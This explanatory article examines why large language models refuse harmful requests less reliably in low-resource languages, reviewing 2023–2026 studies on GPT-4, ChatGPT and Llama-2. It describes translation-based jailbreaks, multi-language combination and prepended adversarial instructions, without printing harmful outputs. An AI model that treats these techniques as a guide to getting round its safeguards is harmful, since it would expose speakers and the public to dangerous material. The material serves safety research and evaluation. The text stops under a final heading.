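# The safety gap between English and other languages in large language models

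## How a language model learns a language and learns to refuse

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in a hundred languages or more. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for hate speech or help building a weapon. Studies have found that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in English. Researchers first measured this gap in 2023, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and it has usually been largest in languages with little text online. The way a model learns a language and learns to refuse requests helps explain the gap.

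### Pretraining and safety training

Developers build a model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece that actually came next gets a little more probability. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, many facts and a fair amount of reasoning. How well it learns a language such as Hausa depends on how much Hausa text is in the training data and how much carries over from other languages.

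Much of what a model learns in English can carry over to another language. *NaijaFacts* (2026), which tested models on factual questions in English and four Nigerian languages, found that accuracy fell least from English to Nigerian Pidgin, even though Pidgin has the smallest Wikipedia of the four, with about 1,600 articles. Pidgin grew out of English, so a model that can read English can read much of it.

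Most pretraining text comes from the web, and a good deal of that comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages and gives the archive away. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports that English accounted for 41.06% of pages in the March 2026 crawl. German came second with 5.98%. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English, so the 41% figure is not a neutral measure of the web. Each developer also filters and reweights the text in its own way, so the mix of languages in a particular model's training data can differ a lot from any web count.

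After pretraining, a model simply continues text. An answer is a plausible continuation of a harmful question, so the model does not refuse. Developers change this by training it further on much smaller, purpose-made collections. These contain example requests with good answers (instruction data) and pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one (preference data). Safety training adds harmful requests to these collections, with a refusal as the good answer. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, which Cohere used for its 101-language model Aya. A teacher model demonstrates safe responses to harmful prompts, and the new model trains on those demonstrations.

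English dominates this stage even more heavily. Peppin and colleagues report that instruction datasets are almost entirely in English, and that most work on preference data has stuck to globally dominant languages such as English and Chinese. Pretraining text already exists and only has to be collected, but people have to create safety examples deliberately, and most of the people and organisations that do so are in a few countries. Fluent annotators are expensive, and the cheaper substitutes, machine translation and model-generated text, work worst in the languages that have the fewest examples. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) write in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that developers tend to turn first to machine-translated data, both to make a system safe and to test it, so a language with poor machine translation can have failures that tests in better-resourced languages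 never reveal.

In most languages, refusal has to carry over from English, much as facts do. If a developer trains a model on thousands of English refusals and none in Hausa, the model may respond to a harmful request in Hausa in one of three ways. It may process the request much as it would the English version, and refuse. It may understand the request well enough to answer it, but fail to connect it to the refusals it learned in English. Or it may understand so little of the Hausa that its answer is nonsense. How often each happens has to be measured.

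Tokenisation puts some languages at a further disadvantage. A model reads text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary with an algorithm that runs over a sample of text and merges sequences that often occur together, so a common English word such as "because" becomes a single token. An Amharic or Burmese word rarely appears in the sample, so the tokeniser splits it into several tokens. The standard encoding of text on computers also stores an English letter in one byte but a Burmese or Ethiopic character in three, and some tokenisers use single bytes as tokens when they meet a rare character. The same sentence therefore takes more tokens in some scripts than in others. Peppin and colleagues show that ChatGPT needed far more tokens for many non-Latin scripts than for Latin script on a set of parallel sentences. Because price and waiting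 time rise with the number of tokens, users of these scripts pay more and wait longer for the same content. Tokenisation may also reduce quality. Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones but did markedly worse at translating into Amharic, and Azime and colleagues hypothesise that the tokenisation of Amharic script is the cause.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

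Researchers classify languages by how much data exists in them. A high-resource language, such as English, Mandarin or French, has a lot of digital text and many labelled datasets, in which people have marked the right answers for a task. A low-resource language has little digital text or few labelled datasets. Hausa and Javanese are low-resource even though each has tens of millions of speakers. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) also includes data quality in the definition, because the little data that exists often represents the language and its speakers poorly.

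The best-known classification of languages by available data comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts some 2,500 languages into six classes by counting their labelled datasets in two large catalogues and their Wikipedia pages, a stand-in for plain text. In its opening example, Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles to Somali's 5,500, and 69 catalogue entries to Somali's 2.

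| Class | Data in 2020 | Example | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Much text, many labelled datasets | English | 7 | 2.5 billion |
| 4 | Much text, fewer labelled datasets | Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too few labelled datasets | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Swahili | 19 | 300 million |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled datasets | Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
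| 0 | Virtually nothing | Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |

A language's class depends little on how many people speak it. Dutch is in class 4, while Swahili, with at least 71 million speakers on a recent estimate, is in class 2, and Bhojpuri, with around 50 million speakers in India and Nepal, is in class 1. The scheme is six years old and crude in places (a dataset counts as one unit whatever its size). It also does not count safety data, which matters for anyone using it to explain refusals.

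Counts of the web are more current, but they depend on whether one counts pages or websites. Burkert and colleagues report that Simplified Chinese, the usual written form of Mandarin, made up 4.99% of pages in the March 2026 crawl, against 41.06% for English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites on 15 August 2026. Chinese accounted for only 1.1% of websites in December 2025, and Hindi, Swahili and Hausa were each below 0.1%. The two figures for Chinese probably differ partly because a huge site counts as one website but as many thousands of pages. Hindi has several hundred million speakers, and Joshi and colleagues place it in their top two classes, yet its share of websites is tiny. Whether it counts as high-resource therefore depends on the measure a study chooses.

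For Swahili and Hausa, absolute amounts are more useful than a share that small. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages, lists the text available in MADLAD, a large multilingual web collection. Swahili has about 2,400 megabytes. Hausa, with 77 million speakers, has 630, or roughly a thousand novels' worth. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media outlets supply 7.0% of the Hausa pages in FineWeb-2, a public collection of non-English web text, but only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Chinese state media also publish a lot, but they make up a small share of the much larger Chinese web. Azime and colleagues found that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb-2's documents, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%.

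A language with few speakers can have a larger share of web pages than one with many. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers and 0.038% of the pages in the March 2026 crawl. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but only 0.010% of the pages because, as Burkert and colleagues note, the Philippine internet is largely in English. Figures this low are rough, since they come from automatic language detection, which probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts.

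### Counting unsafe responses

A typical study sends a model the same harmful requests in several languages and sorts the answers into refusals, harmful help and unclear responses, which are nonsensical or don't address the request. The unsafe-response rate is the share of answers that are harmful help, but this definition leaves open how to treat the unclear responses.

In an invented example, a model receives 100 harmful requests in Hausa and produces 60 refusals, 20 harmful answers and 20 unclear ones. The unsafe-response rate over all answers is 20 out of 100, or 20%. A researcher might drop the unclear answers because they don't show whether the model would refuse a request it understood. The rate is then 20 out of 80, or 25%. Published studies use both denominators.

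A five-point difference can be enough to reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose the same model, given the same 100 requests in English, refuses 78 and gives harmful answers to 22, with no unclear answers. Its English rate is 22% whether or not unclear answers are counted. Hausa then looks slightly safer than English when all answers are counted, but less safe when the unclear ones are dropped.

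Both methods are valid. The 20% figure is the chance that a person who sends such a request gets harmful help. The 25% figure is the chance of harmful help when the model gives an intelligible answer, which is closer to what safety training is supposed to control. The two rates are nearly equal when unclear answers are rare, but they can differ widely in low-resource languages. In GPT-4 results that Peppin and colleagues reproduce, harmful and irrelevant answers both became more common as resources fell. Readers can work out either rate if a study reports all three counts, but rates calculated by different methods are not comparable.

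Sorting answers into safe and unsafe is itself uncertain. Studies often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Peppin and colleagues warn that such judges are probably less reliable in lower-resource languages, where the unsafe-response rate tends to be highest.

### The safety gap and the capability gap

The safety gap is the difference between a model's safety results in English and in another language on matched tests. If a model gives harmful help to 5% of requests in English and to 20% of the same requests in Hausa, the gap is 15 percentage points. Matching the tests is difficult because translation errors can remove a prompt's harmful intent or make it meaningless. A harmless answer to such a prompt makes the model look safer than it is.

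The capability gap is the corresponding difference in ability, such as in scores on a translated knowledge test. Azime and colleagues compiled scores on seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages, while Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, averaged 70.0 and 39.6. The gap varies at least as much among newer models. When *NaijaFacts* tested models in Nigerian languages on facts about Britain and the United States, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of the knowledge they had shown in English. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the French Mistral Large 3 kept about a third.

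A model's ability in a language closely follows the amount of data in that language, at least on some tests. Across 29 languages, Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the quality of a model's translations and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, though the disadvantage of low-resource languages has shrunk with successive model releases. Whether refusal follows the same pattern needs separate evidence, because the gaps between languages in ability and in refusal can move in opposite directions.

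In the invented Hausa case, suppose that the developer adds Hausa text to pretraining and the 20 unclear answers become intelligible. If they divide as the other 80 did, with one harmful answer for every three refusals, five of them will be harmful, and the rate of harmful answers will rise from 20% to 25% of the total. The model will be better at Hausa but, by that measure, less safe in it. The rate will hold steady or fall only if refusal improves along with comprehension.

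A safety gap also exposes different people to different harms, some of which fall on the language's own speakers. Someone who writes to a model in Hausa, without trying to bypass its safeguards, may receive hateful or dangerous material that the model would have withheld in English. Peppin and colleagues stress that many such harms can occur without anyone having bad intentions. Some would not appear in an English test set. When Cohere had annotators write harmful test prompts in eight languages, it asked them to mark whether each harm was recognisable worldwide or tied to a particular culture or history.

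Misuse is a separate problem that depends little on who speaks the language. Machine translation is free and easy to use, so anyone can exploit a weak safeguard in Hausa, including people who know no Hausa. The relevant figures therefore differ. For speakers, they are the rate at which safeguards fail in their own language and the number of speakers who use the model. For misuse, a low average failure rate across thirty languages can be misleading, because a person needs only one poorly guarded language in which the model's answers are good enough to be useful. A wide capability gap therefore limits misuse to some degree, but it also leaves the language's own speakers with a worse model.

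## 2023: the first measurements on GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Three research groups independently published measurements of the safety gap in October 2023. Two tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and two tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, which the studies call ChatGPT. The groups used different test requests, so comparing their results on the same model gives some idea of how much the size of the gap depends on the test.

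### GPT-4 in thirteen languages

The most quoted figures come from a Brown University paper, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023). The researchers used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public English test set, into twelve languages. They sent every version to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. Translation was the only technique they used to jailbreak the model, which means getting answers that its safety training should have prevented.

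An answer counted as harmful if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one step towards it. It counted as a refusal if GPT-4 declined or replied that it didn't understand the language. Everything else counted as unclear, including nonsense, misreadings of the request, and descriptions of something dangerous that gave the user nothing to act on.

| Language | Resource level | Harmful (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) | Harmful, leaving out unclear answers (%) |
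|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Italian | High | 0.58 | 99.23 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Mandarin | High | 2.69 | 95.96 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| Arabic | High | 3.65 | 93.85 | 2.50 | 3.7 |
| Hindi | High | 6.54 | 91.92 | 1.54 | 6.6 |
| Ukrainian | Mid | 2.31 | 95.96 | 1.73 | 2.4 |
| Hebrew | Mid | 7.12 | 91.92 | 0.96 | 7.2 |
| Thai | Mid | 10.38 | 85.96 | 3.66 | 10.8 |
| Bengali | Mid | 13.27 | 80.77 | 5.96 | 14.1 |
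| Guarani | Low | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 | 46.6 |
| Hmong | Low | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 | 86.2 |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 | 48.8 |
| Zulu | Low | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 | 75.6 |

GPT-4 gave harmful help with 5 of the 520 requests in English, 14 in Mandarin, 69 in Bengali and 276 in Zulu. Of the six resource classes defined by Joshi and colleagues, classes 0 to 2 count as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource, and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource. All four low-resource languages had a higher harmful rate than any mid- or high-resource language. But Ukrainian, a mid-resource language, had a slightly lower rate than Mandarin and a much lower rate than Hindi, which are both high-resource.

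Unclear answers affect how the languages compare. About two thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because it identified the language or translated the request into English instead of acting on it. Guarani's harmful rate of 15.96% is close to Bengali's 13.27%, but GPT-4 refused 81% of the Bengali requests and only 18% of the Guarani ones. Zulu has the highest harmful rate when all answers are counted, but Hmong has the highest when unclear answers are excluded, at 86% compared with Zulu's 76%.

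### What the 79% figure counts

The most widely repeated figure from Yong and colleagues' study, 79.04%, is the share of requests for which GPT-4 gave harmful help in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). It describes a persistent person who tries each request in all four languages and needs only one to work. The average rate for a single language is 35%.

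The combined figure is much higher because different languages often failed on different requests. More than half of the requests that produced no harmful answer in Zulu produced one in at least one of the other three languages. Combining languages also raised the rate in the better-resourced groups, but only to 21.92% for the four mid-resource languages and 10.96% for the high-resource group.

A plain-language summary of the paper, also titled *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, 2024), may explain why readers took 79% for a single language's rate. It gives Zulu as its example of a low-resource language and says in the same sentence that the method works "nearly 80% of the time". It explains the combined figure only further down. The combined figure is reasonable for assessing misuse, but the rate relevant to a Zulu speaker is the 53% for Zulu.

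The 53% figure doesn't measure how useful the harmful answers were. Yong and colleagues report that many of them were coherent and on topic when translated back into English, though less detailed than the answers GPT-4 gave to a well-known English jailbreak. But when Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 43% result for Scots Gaelic in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they found the answers generally vacuous or incoherent. In one case, the original paper had printed only the opening of an alarming answer, and the full answers that Souly and colleagues obtained contained nothing a person could act on.

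The groups disagree partly because they scored harmfulness differently. The 2023 study labelled an answer harmful if it contained even one relevant step. Souly and colleagues score a refusal as zero and any other answer as the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. A vague answer with a single relevant step would count fully in the 2023 study but score very low under their method. They also point out that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts are requests for the same thing, so a weakness on that one request can change the rate by almost five percentage points.

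The criticism applies less to the refusal figures. GPT-4 refused 99% of the requests in English and 17% in Zulu, and the quality of the Zulu answers doesn't change that difference. This is strong evidence that refusal carried over poorly from English to Zulu, but weaker evidence that translation gave people dangerous help.

Yong and colleagues call their work preliminary. They tested one model, and they say their results show how translation gets past the safeguards but not why, since OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages. They relied on machine translation and did not check whether the unclear answers came from bad translations of the requests or from GPT-4's weak command of the languages. They shared their findings with OpenAI before publishing.

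### MultiJail: native translations, with and without an attack

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore began with a pilot study of ChatGPT, using 15 harmful requests machine-translated into 30 languages. The average rate of unsafe responses was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. Both people and GPT-4 graded the responses. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 to grade responses in the main study.

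The main study's dataset, MultiJail, has 315 requests. Fifteen are from the pilot, which took them from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and 300 are from a red-teaming collection that Anthropic had released. Native speakers translated the requests from English into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. Deng and colleagues classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource if between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if below 0.1%. Bengali is low-resource by this measure, though the Brown group had classed it as mid-resource.

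For ordinary use, they sent the translated requests as they were.

| Language | Resource level | ChatGPT, harmful (%) | GPT-4, harmful (%) | GPT-4, unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Reference | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Mandarin | High | 2.22 | 3.49 | 0.00 |
| Italian | High | 2.86 | 2.54 | 0.32 |
| Vietnamese | High | 7.94 | 4.76 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | Medium | 6.03 | 3.49 | 1.27 |
| Korean | Medium | 9.84 | 3.81 | 0.63 |
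| Thai | Medium | 18.10 | 5.08 | 0.95 |
| Bengali | Low | 28.25 | 12.70 | 4.13 |
| Swahili | Low | 7.94 | 6.35 | 1.59 |
| Javanese | Low | 8.57 | 11.43 | 13.33 |

The GPT-4 rates for English, Mandarin, Arabic and Bengali are within a percentage point of those from the Brown study. The two studies used different requests, translators and graders, so their agreement is the best reason to trust the 2023 results for these four languages. The Thai rates differ more, at 5.08% here and 10.38% in the Brown study, which used AdvBench.

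Deng and colleagues conclude that users of low-resource languages were about three times as likely as users of high-resource ones to encounter harmful content. The group averages support this, at 10.16% against 3.60% on GPT-4 and 14.92% against 4.34% on ChatGPT. But each group has only three languages, and Bengali raises the low-resource average on ChatGPT considerably. Without it, that average drops to 8.3%, below the medium-resource average of 11.32%. Also on ChatGPT, Swahili had the same rate as Vietnamese, a high-resource language, and the rate for Thai, a medium-resource language, was more than twice that of Swahili or Javanese. GPT-4's results fit the trend better, since all three low-resource languages had higher rates than all the others. In 2026, researchers reanalysed the dataset to see whether the gap follows a language's resources.

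Translation quality made little difference. When Deng and colleagues replaced the native speakers' translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe responses over the nine languages rose from 10.19% to 11.15%. This gives some support to the Brown results, at least for languages that Google Translate handles reasonably well, but it probably doesn't extend to Hmong or Guarani.

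To test deliberate misuse, Deng and colleagues placed a known jailbreak instruction, in English, in front of every request. ChatGPT then gave harmful answers to 72.06% of requests in English and an average of 80.92% in the other nine languages. GPT-4's figures were 28.25% and 40.71%. With this instruction added, a language's resource level made little difference. GPT-4 averaged 40.21% for high-resource languages, 37.14% for medium and 44.76% for low, and ChatGPT's three averages were within three points of one another. They suggest that the adversarial instruction dominates the model's behaviour, so the language of the request has little effect.

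They also calculated combined rates, counting a request if any of the languages produced a harmful answer. GPT-4's combined rate was 27.30% for ordinary requests and 79.05% with the adversarial instruction. The second rate almost matches the Brown group's 79.04% by coincidence, as the two studies used different requests and languages, and the Brown group used no adversarial instruction.

### XSafety: a broader test of ten large languages

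The third study covered more kinds of harm. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built XSafety, a dataset of 2,800 items in each of ten widely spoken languages, with 200 items for each of 14 safety issues. Seven of the issues are fairly plain categories, such as insults, illegal activity and mental health. Six are types of manipulative instruction, such as telling the model to ignore the earlier part of a prompt. The last is common sense about physical safety. Most of the items came from a Chinese dataset, from which the researchers removed those specific to China. Professional translators corrected machine translations of the items in two rounds.

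The researchers tested ChatGPT, Google's PaLM-2, Meta's Llama-2 and Vicuna, an open model trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. They left GPT-4 out of the main test. They translated the answers into English with Google Translate, then used ChatGPT to judge whether they were safe. All four models gave unsafe answers more often in every other language they supported than in English. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 1.0% in English, 8.1% in Mandarin, 18.3% in Hindi and 37.4% in Bengali.

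Later work often converts these rates into harmlessness scores, which are 100 minus the unsafe rate. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) lists these scores and adds each model's worst language beside its average. ChatGPT scored 99.0 in English and 91.9 in Mandarin, PaLM-2 scored 89.7 and 78.4, and Llama-2 scored 85.4 and 73.5.

XSafety mixes safety with ability more than the other two tests do. Its common-sense items are multiple-choice questions with a reference answer, so a model can do badly on them because it lacks the knowledge. Wang and colleagues found common sense the hardest of the 14 issues for ChatGPT. The judge also had to label every answer safe or unsafe, with no category for nonsense. This may explain Vicuna's strange result in Bengali, an unsafe rate of 81.6%. Deng and colleagues, who included an "unclear" category, rated 23.49%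 of Vicuna's Bengali answers harmful and 74.60% unclear. The two studies used different requests and versions of Vicuna, but the XSafety judge probably counted many nonsensical answers as unsafe.

Wang and colleagues name two main limitations of their study. Their proposed remedy does not close the gap, and they used a model to judge the answers. In a check of 1,400 answers, people agreed with the judge 88.5% of the time. An error rate of about one in nine is high when the study is measuring a difference of seven points, so two people also graded 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and Llama-2 on five of the 14 issues. They found 2.3% of ChatGPT's answers unsafe in English and 5.8% in Mandarin, a gap of 3.5 points. For Llama-2 they found 16.0% and 40.3%, a gap of about 24 points.

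Newer models were also inaccurate judges. The 2024 version of the paper reports that Claude 3 marked 85.1% of ChatGPT's answers as unsafe and Google's Gemini marked 44.8%, while people judged only 7.7% unsafe. Rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

### How far behind English was Mandarin?

The three studies' results for Mandarin seem to conflict. GPT-4 was nearly as safe in Mandarin as in English, but on XSafety, ChatGPT, PaLM-2 and Llama-2 did 7 to 12 points worse in Mandarin.

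| Test | Model | English, unsafe (%) | Mandarin, unsafe (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | GPT-4 | 0.96 | 2.69 | 1.7 |
| MultiJail | GPT-4 | 0.95 | 3.49 | 2.5 |
| MultiJail | ChatGPT | 0.63 | 2.22 | 1.6 |
| MultiJail with adversarial instruction | GPT-4 | 28.25 | 41.90 | 13.7 |
| XSafety | ChatGPT | 1.0 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| XSafety | PaLM-2 | 10.3 | 21.6 | 11.3 |
| XSafety | Llama-2 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 11.9 |

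ChatGPT's results suggest that the size of the gap depended on the test, though GPT-4 may also have been the better model. The same version of ChatGPT had a gap of 1.6 points on MultiJail and 7.1 on XSafety, probably in part because XSafety includes manipulative instructions. GPT-4 did nearly 14 points worse in Mandarin than in English once Deng and colleagues added their adversarial instruction. The 2023 evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that GPT-4 refused plain harmful requests in Mandarin almost as reliably as in English. The small gaps also rest on few cases, since GPT-4 gave only 3 harmful answers in English and 11 in Mandarin on MultiJail.

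In the 2024 version of the XSafety paper, Wang and colleagues also found the gap in Claude 3 and Gemini. In a small test on four of the issues, Claude 3's unsafe rate was 6.2% in English and 15.5% in Mandarin, and Gemini's was 8.6% in English and 14.6% in Mandarin.

The amount of Mandarin text in pretraining doesn't explain Mandarin's position very well. Wang and colleagues list Llama-2's training data as 0.13% Chinese, 0.13% Russian and 0.16% French, yet the model's unsafe rate was 26.5% in Mandarin, 17.7% in Russian and 16.8% in French. Refusals learned in English may carry over more easily to French and Russian because those languages have more in common with English, but none of the three studies tested this.

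### Mismatched generalisation

The usual explanation for these results comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), a paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt that appeared about three months before them. It proposes two reasons why safety training breaks down. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, as the adversarial instruction in MultiJail did. The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities in areas where it never learned to refuse.

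Yong and colleagues apply this second idea to languages. On this account, GPT-4 learned enough Zulu in pretraining to answer a request, but its safety training, mostly in English, did not carry over to Zulu. Harmful answers should then be most common in languages that the model knows well enough to answer in, but not well enough for its English refusals to carry over. GPT-4's results roughly fit this prediction. Its rate of harmful answers was 1% in English and 53% in Zulu. The rates in Hmong and Guarani were lower than in Zulu, and most of the answers in those two languages were unclear.

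Deng and colleagues found that Vicuna, which had no safety training of its own, gave harmful answers most often in English, at a rate of 57.14%. That is what one would expect if ability alone decides how much harmful help a model gives. When they translated the adversarial instruction along with the requests, ChatGPT's average harmful rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%. The drop was largest in low-resource languages, perhaps because the model understood too little of the instruction to follow it.

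To help ChatGPT apply its English safety training in other languages, Wang and colleagues instructed it to think in English before replying in the user's language. On three of the harder safety issues, its average rate of unsafe responses across Mandarin, Russian, Japanese and French fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. The rate fell from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian, but only from 23.7% to 20.3% in Japanese. This suggests that the model could often draw on its English refusals in other languages but did not do so by default. However, they report no comparison with a neutral extra instruction, so some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with English.

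If missing coverage is the problem, the obvious remedy is safety data in more languages, which Deng and colleagues later tried with ChatGPT. But mismatched generalisation describes the pattern more than it explains the mechanism. A model might give a harmful answer in Zulu because it doesn't recognise that the request is harmful. Or it might recognise the harm and still not refuse, because the link between recognising harm and refusing formed only in English. Researchers can't tell which is happening by counting harmful answers, because both would produce the same answers.

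## 2024 to 2026: where in training the gap arises

A model may be unsafe in Hausa because its pretraining data contained too little Hausa, or because its developer never trained it to refuse in Hausa. If safety examples are missing, the developer can translate a few thousand of them. If the model can barely process Hausa, those examples may have little effect, and it first needs training on much more ordinary Hausa text.

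### Llama-2 before and after safety training

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried to find out which explanation is right. They first gave GPT-4 machine-translated AdvBench requests and used GPT-4 itself to judge the answers. Of the clear answers, between 0% and 2% were harmful in nine high-resource languages, including Mandarin, and between 25% and 38% in nine low-resource ones, including Hausa (32%), Javanese (34%) and Igbo (38%). Unclear answers were common in the low-resource languages, and including them in the total lowers the Hausa rate to 24%. The paper's introduction gives 35% as the low-resource figure, but the nine languages average 30%.

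Outsiders can't examine GPT-4 as it was before safety training, so Shen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023 both with and without safety training. They used five high-resource languages (English, Mandarin, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Halh Mongolian and Kamba, a language of Kenya).

They compared the model without safety training to three safety-trained versions. The first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from harmful prompts paired with ethical responses, here translated into all the test languages. The second added reinforcement learning. A separate reward model learned to score answers from translated preference data, and the main model then learned to produce answers that score well. The third was Meta's official chat model, which Meta had safety-trained itself.

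| Version of Llama-2-7B | High-resource, harmful (%) | Low-resource, harmful (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

The gap was small before safety training and grew under all three methods. Meta's training reduced the harmful rate by 41.8 points in the high-resource languages and 23.4 points in the low-resource ones. The paper gives the first figure as 44.8. All three of its high-resource reductions are three points too large, apparently because they were calculated from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, repeats the error, giving a reduction of about 45%.

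Unclear answers complicate the comparison. Shen and colleagues report how often each version gave a relevant answer in each language, so readers can calculate what share of all answers were harmful, refusals or unclear.

| Version and languages | Harmful (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training, high-resource | 25 | 8 | 67 |
| No safety training, low-resource | 20 | 5 | 75 |
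| Meta's chat model, high-resource | 32 | 58 | 9 |
| Meta's chat model, low-resource | 21 | 16 | 63 |

By this measure, the chat model gave harmful help more often in the high-resource languages, because most of its answers in the low-resource languages were useless. The safety gap is clearer in the refusals, which rose from 8% to 58% in the high-resource languages but only from 5% to 16% in the low-resource ones. These figures all depend on GPT-4's judgement of machine-translated answers, since Shen and colleagues could not afford a high-quality human evaluation.

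### Does the bottleneck lie in pretraining?

Shen and colleagues place the bottleneck in pretraining, although these results seem to point to safety training, since the gap is small without it and large with it. They rule out an imbalance in the safety data because they had balanced it across the languages. They also tried fine-tuning on one language at a time. English examples halved the harmful rate in English, from 86% to 43%, but with Kamba examples the rate in Kamba went from 74% to 75%.

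The reward model's results support the same conclusion. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in the low-resource ones, no better than guessing. A reward model that can't tell a good Igbo answer from a bad one can't train another model to prefer the good one. Shen and colleagues think it failed because Llama-2 had learned too little of these languages in pretraining.

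The small gap before safety training is weak evidence for either side. A model that refuses almost nothing will have similar refusal rates in every language, so the gap could appear only after safety training began, whatever its underlying cause.

The results for individual languages fit the pretraining explanation less well than the averages do. With translated examples in all the languages, the harmful rate in Hausa fell from 89% to 69%, a 20-point drop that matches the high-resource average. The rate fell by 12 points in Igbo, 10 in Mongolian, 6 in Urdu and 1 in Kamba. Kamba, which Shen and colleagues chose for the single-language test, therefore gained least from translated safety data, and the same test on Hausa might have given a different result.

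The English-only experiment gives some support to the opposite explanation. In Mandarin, Spanish, Portuguese and French, the average rate of harmful answers was 75% before safety training. Fine-tuning on English examples reduced it only to 71%, and in French the rate rose. Fine-tuning on examples in all the languages reduced it to 59%. So refusals learned in English transferred poorly to these four languages, and most of the reduction came from adding translated examples. Some of these changes may be noise, because well over half of the fine-tuned model's answers were unclear and were left out of the calculation.

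Balanced data can also differ in quality between languages. Shen and colleagues relied on machine translation, which is probably much worse in Kamba or Igbo than in French. Garbled examples could make safety training fail even in a language the model knows. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation adds noise to their evaluation, but they don't measure how much it adds in each language.

Shen and colleagues tested the pretraining explanation most directly with ALMA, a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained further on multilingual text. After the same fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate in the low-resource languages was 68.2%, against 70.6% for ordinary Llama-2. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that more multilingual pretraining helps. But the rate in the high-resource languages also fell, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. They don't report how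 much Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian or Urdu text ALMA was trained on, so the test is weak evidence either way.

Pretraining therefore looks like the main obstacle in Kamba, while missing safety examples seem to matter more in Spanish and French. Hausa appears to gain from safety data despite being low-resource. Shen and colleagues call scarce pretraining text a possible origin of the gap, but later work sometimes presents their conclusion as firmer. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) cite them for the view that safety failures are "highly related" to uneven pretraining, though they also blame a shortage of preference data in native languages. *LSR* emphasizes safety training, which is concentrated in high-resource languages and transfers less well to distant ones.

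### How little Mandarin Llama-2 read

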